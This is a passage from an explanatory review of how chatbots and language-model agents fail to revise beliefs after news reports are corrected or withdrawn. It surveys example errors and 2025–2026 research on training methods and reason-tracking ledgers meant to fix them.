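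In two other cases, a chatbot gave outdated information while citing a page that had the current facts. ChatGPT named Francis as pope while citing a page that contained news of his successor, according to the EBU toolkit. In May 2025, Gemini described Trump's re-election to Radio France as only a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

But a citation is weak evidence that the model used the page. Jevin West, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post in 2024 that most chatbot citations were "post-hoc", meaning the system added them after the answer. If that was still true in 2025, ChatGPT could have answered from its weights and attached the page afterwards. Copilot's answer is stronger evidence that the model used its source, because the answer itself included the date of Francis's death.

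A chatbot can also repeat a forecast after the outcome is known. In June 2025, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that the NASA astronauts were expected to return in February 2025, although they had been back for months. No one had withdrawn the forecast, but it was clearly out of date because February had already passed.

### Outcomes announced early and misread headlines

The opposite error is to report an expected outcome before it happens. Apple's iPhones can condense several notifications into one short line. In January 2025, the BBC reported that one such summary of its alerts had named Luke Littler the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final. Littler had just won his semi-final, and he went on to win the title.

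Apple's model may have predicted the result and reported it as fact, or it may have misread an alert about the semi-final. Other errors from the same feature suggest a misreading. In December 2024, the BBC complained about a summary of its alerts containing the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Nobody expected him to do so, which makes prediction an unlikely explanation. Another summary turned an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into "Netanyahu arrested".

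Apple's feature summarises alerts already on the phone and does not search the web, so retrieval cannot explain these errors. A headline of a few words leaves little room for the context that would prevent a misreading. Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025.

Littler won the final a day later, which made the summary true, so anyone who checked it after that would have found nothing wrong. To detect premature announcements, testers have to record answers before the event or examine events that the favourite lost.

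The American figure skater Ilia Malinin was one such favourite. Many articles had described him as the likely men's champion at the 2026 Winter Olympics before he lost on February 13. A chatbot that relied on those articles could have named him as the winner, though there appears to be no independent record of one doing so. The six-chatbot audit was running that week, but none of its published examples concerns the event.

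Malinin's defeat is therefore not yet evidence about how models handle reversals. A useful record would include the probability of a Malinin win that a chatbot gave before the final skate, its answers in the hours afterwards and the pages it retrieved each time. Without that probability, nobody can tell whether the chatbot itself had been nearly certain he would win or had only read articles by people who were.

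### How often it happens, and which part fails

Journalists publish these cases because the answers were wrong, and nobody knows how many correct answers the same chatbots gave that day. Counting incidents does not give an error rate either. The AI Incident Database's *AI Chatbots Reportedly Inaccurately Conveyed Real-Time Political News* treats the events of July 2024 as a single incident, and its only source is the Washington Post article.

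In the six-chatbot audit, 27 of the 12,600 answers (0.2%) had errors classed as confusion about time. If every error from a page with different details had also come from an outdated article, the total would be 517, or 4.1%. But these are shares of all questions about the day's news, most of which probably didn't involve a superseded report. If 42 of the 2,100 questions had concerned a corrected or reversed report, a chatbot could have answered all 42 wrongly and still scored 98%.

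The cause of a particular error is also hard to establish from outside. When a chatbot names the wrong pope, the routing system may have skipped the search, the search may have returned an old page, or the model may have ignored a new one. The user sees the same wrong answer in each case. The audit's three judges all disagreed about the cause of 141 errors.

Rerunning a question with only the right documents, as Hu and colleagues did, can distinguish a search failure from a reading failure, but it requires the documents that the system originally retrieved. A company could log those documents and its system's decision to search. Outside researchers usually get only the answer and its citations. For the two Gemini models in the audit, the citations were redirect links that the researchers' software could not trace to a page.

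## Training and system designs meant to improve revision

In 2026, researchers tried to stop chatbots from repeating superseded reports by retraining the model or by building a program around it that tracks which claims still hold. Training produced large gains on the tasks the models practised and smaller, less certain gains on other tasks. Programs that record the reasons for each claim handled withdrawn reports almost perfectly, as long as a model filled in the records correctly.

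### BeliefTrack: a reward for the right set of beliefs

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to list every possibility that the evidence still allows. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, has two tasks. In Rule Discovery, a model gets a list of candidate rules and learns which triples of numbers fit the hidden rule, one triple at a time. In Circuit Diagnosis, the candidates are faults such as an open switch, and the evidence consists of instrument readings. A program computes the correct list after every message.

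In an invented Rule Discovery example, the three candidate rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum exceeds 10, and that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

| Message | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) fits | Ascending; small difference |
| (1, 2, 9) does not fit | Small difference |
| (2, 3, 4) fits | Small difference |
| "An expert is sure that the rule concerns the sum." | Small difference |
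| Correction: (1, 2, 9) does fit | Ascending |

BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure. A model fails to stay if its list is wrong after it sees redundant evidence, such as (2, 3, 4) here. It fails to isolate if it gets the list right without the remark about the expert but wrong when the remark is included. It fails to update if it does not reach the new list after the correction. In this example, reaching the new list requires bringing back a rule that the model had correctly excluded.

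The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was the number of candidate rules in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. It falls when the model drops a rule that is still possible or keeps one that is not. If two rules remain possible, for example, a model gets 1/2 for listing only one of them and 2/3 for listing both plus a wrong one.

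These are the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B, the newer of the two models that Xu and colleagues trained, in per cent:

| Version | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolate | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 | 60 | 84 | 43 | 63 | 95 |
| With instructions | 49 | 69 | 81 | 47 | 64 | 81 |
| Trained on rules | 6 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 35 |
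| Trained on circuits | 31 | 34 | 42 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

A case counts as a failure if the model errs in any of three attempts, so a model that errs in 30% of single attempts would fail 66% of cases if its errors were independent. In a pilot test on 135 Rule Discovery cases with irrelevant messages, error rates were 20% for GPT-5.2, 32% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 47% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The study has no results for the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models.

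Instructing the model to keep a list of valid evidence and recheck every candidate after a correction helped the older Qwen2.5-7B on some measures but made Qwen3.5-9B worse on four of six. Training cut failure rates by an average of 70.9% across both models. The average cut was 86.5% when the training and test tasks were the same and 55% when they differed.

The 55% is still a large gain on a task that the model had not practised, and the training included no irrelevant messages either. But in both tasks the model receives all the candidates in advance and crosses them off, whereas a model following reports on election night would not be given a list of the conclusions that might need changing.

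BeliefTrack also defines in advance which messages count as evidence. Appeals to authority misled the untrained models most, and the right response was always to ignore them. In news, however, a statement by an election official is often the best evidence available. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way could filter out too much. Every correction in the test also changes the correct list, so the test omits cases where a withdrawal should leave the answer unchanged. Park and colleagues found heavy over-retraction in those cases.

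The researchers also tried steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. They averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations on cases that only the trained model got right, then added that average to the original model's activations on new cases. This reduced failures by 46.1% on average, by 49% to 92% on rules but only 13% to 24% on circuits. Because steering requires a model that has already been trained, it is more useful for studying what training changed than for replacing training.

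Some of the original model's failures arose late in the process. When asked to rank the candidates, it sometimes put a correct one first but left it off its list. Guo and colleagues found something similar using probes, which could still read the current value inside models that answered with an old one.

### Supersede: training a model to keep better notes

In BeliefTrack, the model can reread all the evidence. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested models with a bounded memory. The model reads one conversation at a time and rewrites its notes, which are limited to 300 characters. It cannot reread the conversation and must answer from the notes alone. Patel used the 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, with about two conversations per question.

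| Model | Correct with the full text | Correct from notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly only with the full text and one only with its notes, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). But much of the gap may come from ordinary forgetting. When asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, rather than giving an outdated location. All 78 questions are about facts that changed, so the comparison cannot show whether notes lose changed facts more often than unchanged ones.

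On 25 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% when the history contained about two conversations to 28% when it contained about 48. Raising the limit on the notes to about 7,150 characters corrected four answers but made four others wrong, so accuracy stayed at 28%. A sample of 25 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from longer notes.

Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on 2,000 invented timelines, rewarding it for giving the current value. The training environment can also penalise stale answers, but this run did not use that option. The average reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and training stopped when nearly every attempt succeeded and the model had nothing more to learn from the timelines.

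On the 78 real questions, the number of correct answers rose from 7 to 13. Patel describes this as closing the gap, which goes well beyond the evidence. The gain comes from a single training run and could easily shrink or disappear in another. After training, the model still scored only 17%, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 58% under the same automatic grading without this training. The result suggests that practice on invented timelines can carry over to real conversations, but the experiment needs repeating with several runs and a better model.

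### Training on exact Bayesian answers

BeliefTrack and Supersede don't ask a model for probabilities, but a model that follows an election also has to judge how far each report should move its beliefs. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this with a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, which is few enough for a program to calculate the exact probability of each with Bayes' rule.

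The researchers trained one version of each model on the flights users actually chose and another on the Bayesian program's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The program itself reaches 81% by then, and random guessing would give 33%.

| Model | Original | Trained on users' choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
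| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Models learn more from the program's guesses, even when those are wrong, than from the right answers. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals which flight the user will choose, so the right answer can't show the model how to use evidence. The program's guess always follows from the evidence so far, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that models learn to stay uncertain for as long as they should by imitating it.

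A follow-up on the same models, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, against 69% for the one trained on users' choices. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the program, it mostly favored the program's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, against 17% for the last choice. Probes could also recover the correct probabilities more accurately from its activations.

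It is less clear whether such training carries over to other tasks. Qiu and colleagues report that it carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping on a website with real products. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) report little transfer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program in three puzzles: working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after a series of comparisons, and guessing a secret word. On puzzles it had practised, the model went from solving none of the circuits to solving 93%, and from needing 32 guesses per word to needing 3.4. When the researchers left one puzzle out of the training, the model showed little of the skill on that puzzle.

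These findings are compatible if training on one task improves only closely similar tasks. Booking hotels and shopping online, like booking flights, require the model to infer what a customer wants. A task about a hidden circuit has much less in common with one about a secret word. Following election news is less similar to booking flights than booking hotels is, so training on flight bookings may do little to improve how a model handles such news.

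Li and colleagues also compared models that learned only the program's actions with models that learned to write out its beliefs before acting. In the circuit puzzle, training on actions alone was nearly enough, because the answers to the model's questions make up most of the solution. In the film task, the action-only models asked useful questions but could not turn the replies into a good recommendation. Models that wrote out the beliefs first did considerably better.

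None of the three studies includes a superseded report. The user's preferences and the hidden circuits stay the same, and nobody takes back an answer. The models therefore practise adding evidence but not removing it, as they would need to after the withdrawal at 22:30 on election night.

### Sleep-like consolidation

Another proposal changes the model's architecture so that old values lose their pull. *Learning to Forget* compares this to sleep, during which the brain weakens some memories and strengthens others. At intervals, the model pauses and reviews the text it has stored in its context window:

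1. A tagger marks an entry as superseded if a later entry appears to concern the same thing.
2. A small network called a forgetting gate gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1.
3. The model adds 5 × ln(r) to the entry's attention score, which multiplies its weight by r⁵. An entry with r = 0.01 keeps only one ten-billionth of its weight.

The full design also merges related entries into summaries, the consolidation step that gives the method its name. The experiments used a version without this step, so they tested only the forgetting.

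The test model had only 793,000 parameters and processed only artificial sequences in which one item took a series of values. It gave the latest value 99.5% of the time after five values, 97.0% after ten, 73.5% after 15 and 16.5% after 30, when 62% of its answers were old values. The paper attributes the decline partly to small amounts of attention leaking to many old entries. If the gate works, that cannot be the whole explanation, because 29 entries with r = 0.01 would together keep about three billionths of their normal weight. More probably, the gate gave some old entries high scores or the current one a low score.

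The comparison with other methods is also weak. An ordinary version of the same small model was right only 8% of the time even when the item had a single value, with nothing to forget. It had not learned the basic task, so its failures with more values are weak evidence of interference. The method has not been tested on large pretrained models or on natural text. Its tagger would also need to distinguish a correction from a late copy of an old report, since both come after the original report and concern the same thing.

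### The election as a ledger

Training changes how a model handles evidence but leaves no record that anyone can check. The alternative is to keep the beliefs in a separate program. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of belief change, Almeida and Casals (2026) argue that programs from the 1970s and 1980s, such as Doyle's truth maintenance system, may hold practical lessons that later theory neglected. Exact revision under AGM, a formal theory of belief revision, is too slow for large collections of beliefs in the worst case. It also requires a ranking of beliefs but gives little guidance on where to get one.

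The survey sorts methods for repeated revision by how much history they keep. Some keep none, and most keep part of it, which influences later revisions. Only methods that keep the full history can undo an earlier revision, which is often necessary when a report is superseded.

A ledger for the invented election would keep the full history in entries with a claim, a source, a time, reasons and a status:

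| Claim | Source and time | Reasons | Status at 21:00 | Status at 22:30 | Status at 23:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has a 97% chance | Forecaster, 20:10 | Forecaster's own data | Stands | Stands | Overtaken |
| Turnout was 61% | Electoral commission, 20:30 | Polling stations' registers | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| The agency's count has A winning | News agency, by 21:00 | Agency's own count | Stands | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
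| A won | Two outlets, 21:00 | Agency's count | Accepted | Open | Rejected |
| A will name a cabinet on Monday | Reader's inference, 21:00 | A won | Accepted | Open | Rejected |
| B won by 312 votes | Officials, 23:40 | Official count | – | – | Accepted |

Suppose the ledger lists a winner only if a count that has not been withdrawn supports it. At 22:30 the program marks the agency's count as withdrawn and traces the claims that depend on it, as Doyle's system would. "A won" and the claim about the cabinet become open, and the turnout figure does not change.

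The ledger can handle the odds in the same way, by storing the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and multiplying the ratios that still stand. The two outlets each contribute a factor of 1, because their entries name the agency as their reason. At 22:30 the program leaves out the agency's factor of 20, and A's chance returns from 99.8% to 97% without the program having to work out how much of the 99.8% came from the agency's report.

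If the officials withdrew their own count at 01:00, the program would drop the factor for that count as well and return to 97%. "A won" would change from rejected back to open, but not to accepted, because the agency's count would still be withdrawn.

### Tests of recorded reasons

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a ledger of this kind, called Tether, for agents that publish software. In one example, a library passes its checks because the model it uses passed, and the model passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two conversations later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked but does not name the library, just as the agency's election-night notice would not mention A's cabinet.

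An agent running OpenAI's gpt-6-luna could check any item before publishing it, but was told to reuse results already in its memory. When its memory held only separate facts, it published 844 of the 1,364 items that no longer passed because something they depended on had failed. Tether stored the same kind of facts but also recorded the reasons for each verdict. When a reason failed, Tether changed the verdict to "unsettled" rather than "failed", which is correct when a verdict has only lost its support. With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 items and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything.

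Two simpler remedies did worse than Tether. When the model was shown the whole memory during both writing and reading, it still published 25% of such items. Marking every verdict unsettled after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks because it retracted more verdicts than necessary.

Tether treats all of a verdict's reasons as necessary. That suits software, where one broken part breaks the whole, but news claims often have alternative reasons. If one outlet had counted the votes itself, "A won" should survive the agency's withdrawal. In *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026), a model that adds an item to a database of linked facts must also write a "receipt" listing alternative sets of evidence, each sufficient on its own. After a retraction, a program keeps the item if at least one set is intact.

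Choudhary used Claude Sonnet to build such a database from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from papers that journals had retracted. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers reduced the share of searches that returned something no longer supported only from 32.2% to 28.0%, because the remaining unsupported material was in links and summaries derived from those facts.

Choudhary checked the receipts using two deletions. One removed the retracted papers, and the other removed every statement that used a certain type of relation. With the evidence removed, Choudhary asked the model five times whether it would still reach its earlier conclusion. The table shows how often the receipt had correctly predicted the outcome, excluding unclear cases.

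| What the receipt covers | Retracted papers removed | One type of relation removed |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that two names mean the same thing | 13 of 19 | 22 of 26 |
| A whole summary | 2 of 6 | 8 of 22 |
| One sentence of a summary | 61 of 61 | 106 of 121 |

The receipts for whole summaries failed because the model listed evidence for separate sentences, while the program treated each set as sufficient for the entire summary. For example, a receipt for "A won. Cabinet on Monday. Turnout 61%" that listed the electoral commission as one sufficient source would preserve all three sentences after the agency's withdrawal. Asking for one receipt per sentence largely solved the problem. However, the samples are small, and the check measures whether the model would repeat its conclusion, not whether the remaining evidence supports it.

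*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a ledger to answer questions about long texts. A language model labels each statement as, for example, an observation, a hypothesis or a revision, and a program records what each claim depends on. After 2,000 turns of conversation, the program could find everything that depended on a withdrawn claim in less than a microsecond. It only follows links, so it avoids the slow consistency checks of exact AGM revision.

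On a stream of numbered facts, over a third of which were later replaced, Qwen2.5-7B found the current value 46% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 98% with the ledger. In these runs, the program received the updates in structured form. On shorter streams, results were almost the same when GPT-4o extracted the updates from plain text. The gain was much smaller in open-ended conversations, where the average score on questions with a revised premise rose from 0.202 to 0.249 out of 1. On questions whose premises had not changed, the ledger made no clear difference. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

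### Where a ledger still depends on the model

A program can follow recorded reasons perfectly and still give a wrong answer if a model recorded them badly. In Wang and colleagues' main test, users stated what an item depended on in the same message that asked for the check, and Tether recorded 99.8% of the links. It recorded 84% when users stated the dependency in an earlier conversation and 66% when they stated it later. The share of failing items that the agent published rose from 0.6% in the main test to 9.4% and 22.1%, respectively. Missing links caused nearly all of these errors, as the agent published 1 of 370 failing items with complete links and 40 of 81 with missing links.

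The choice of model also matters. The agent published 11% of the failing items when one Qwen3.5 model kept the memory and 30% when another did. The weaker Qwen3.5 model missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, while gpt-6-luna missed 1.7%. He and colleagues found similar differences. On a 13-turn conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.91 out of 1 for labelling statements and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.59.

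If the second outlet's election-night article omits only "according to the agency", the ledger records it as an independent count. The withdrawal then removes just one of two reasons to believe "A won", so the claim stays accepted, at 99.8% instead of 97%.

Matching a correction to the stored items it affects is difficult even when every article names its source. Wang and colleagues found an example in real software warnings, some of which stated only a range of affected versions. When a user mentioned one of these warnings in passing, the model usually failed to connect it with the stored items. The agent then published two thirds of the affected versions, with or without Tether. A news correction that refers to "figures in an earlier report" would pose the same problem.

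Judging sources is harder still, and none of these three studies tests it. Wang and colleagues' agent can resolve any unsettled verdict with a tool that always reports correctly whether an item passes, but a reader at 22:30 has no such tool. The ledger also depends on the estimated factors of 20 for the agency and 10,000 for the officials, and if either estimate is bad, exact arithmetic will not correct it.

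### Comparing the remedies

Each approach has its own test, so the results in the table cannot be used to rank them. The approaches address different parts of the problem, and a system may need several. For example, a system with a ledger still needs better reasoning. On ReviseQA, GPT-4o answered correctly through all seven changes in only 35% of the puzzles even when He and colleagues gave it the relevant current premises, compared with 24% with ordinary retrieval.

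| Approach | What it fixes | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct beliefs (Xu and colleagues) | Wrong changes after redundant, corrected or irrelevant messages | 70.9% fewer failures on average in two small Qwen models | News, where nobody lists the candidates or marks what counts as evidence |
| Fine-tuning on withdrawals (Park and colleagues) | Dropping answers that still have support | Gains of 32 to 53 points in five open models | Carries over poorly to other tasks |
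| Training to keep notes (Patel) | Losing the current fact from a bounded memory | 7 to 13 correct out of 78 in one run of a 3B model | Whether the gain is repeatable |
| Training on Bayesian guesses (Qiu and colleagues) | Too little learning from new evidence | 37–38% to 68–76% in three small models | Withdrawn evidence and unfamiliar tasks |
| Sleep-like forgetting (*Learning to Forget*) | Interference from old values | 97% right after ten values, 16.5% after 30, in a tiny model | Pretrained models and natural text |
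| Redirecting attention (Guo and colleagues) | Choosing an old value in the prompt | 5–47% to 81–95% in five small models | Needs a program that already finds the current value |
| Deciding at storage time (CUPMem) | Old memories that a new remark undermines | 68% against 8.7% for GPT-4o mini alone | Whether it drops memories that are still true |
| Repairing a summary (Zou and colleagues) | Outdated details in existing text | Faithfulness of 0.54 to 0.69, against 0.86 for rewriting | Withdrawals, and changes that affect the whole text |
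| Ledger of reasons (Wang and colleagues) | Conclusions that have lost their support | 62% to 0.3% of failing items published with gpt-6-luna | Extracting reasons, matching claims and judging sources |
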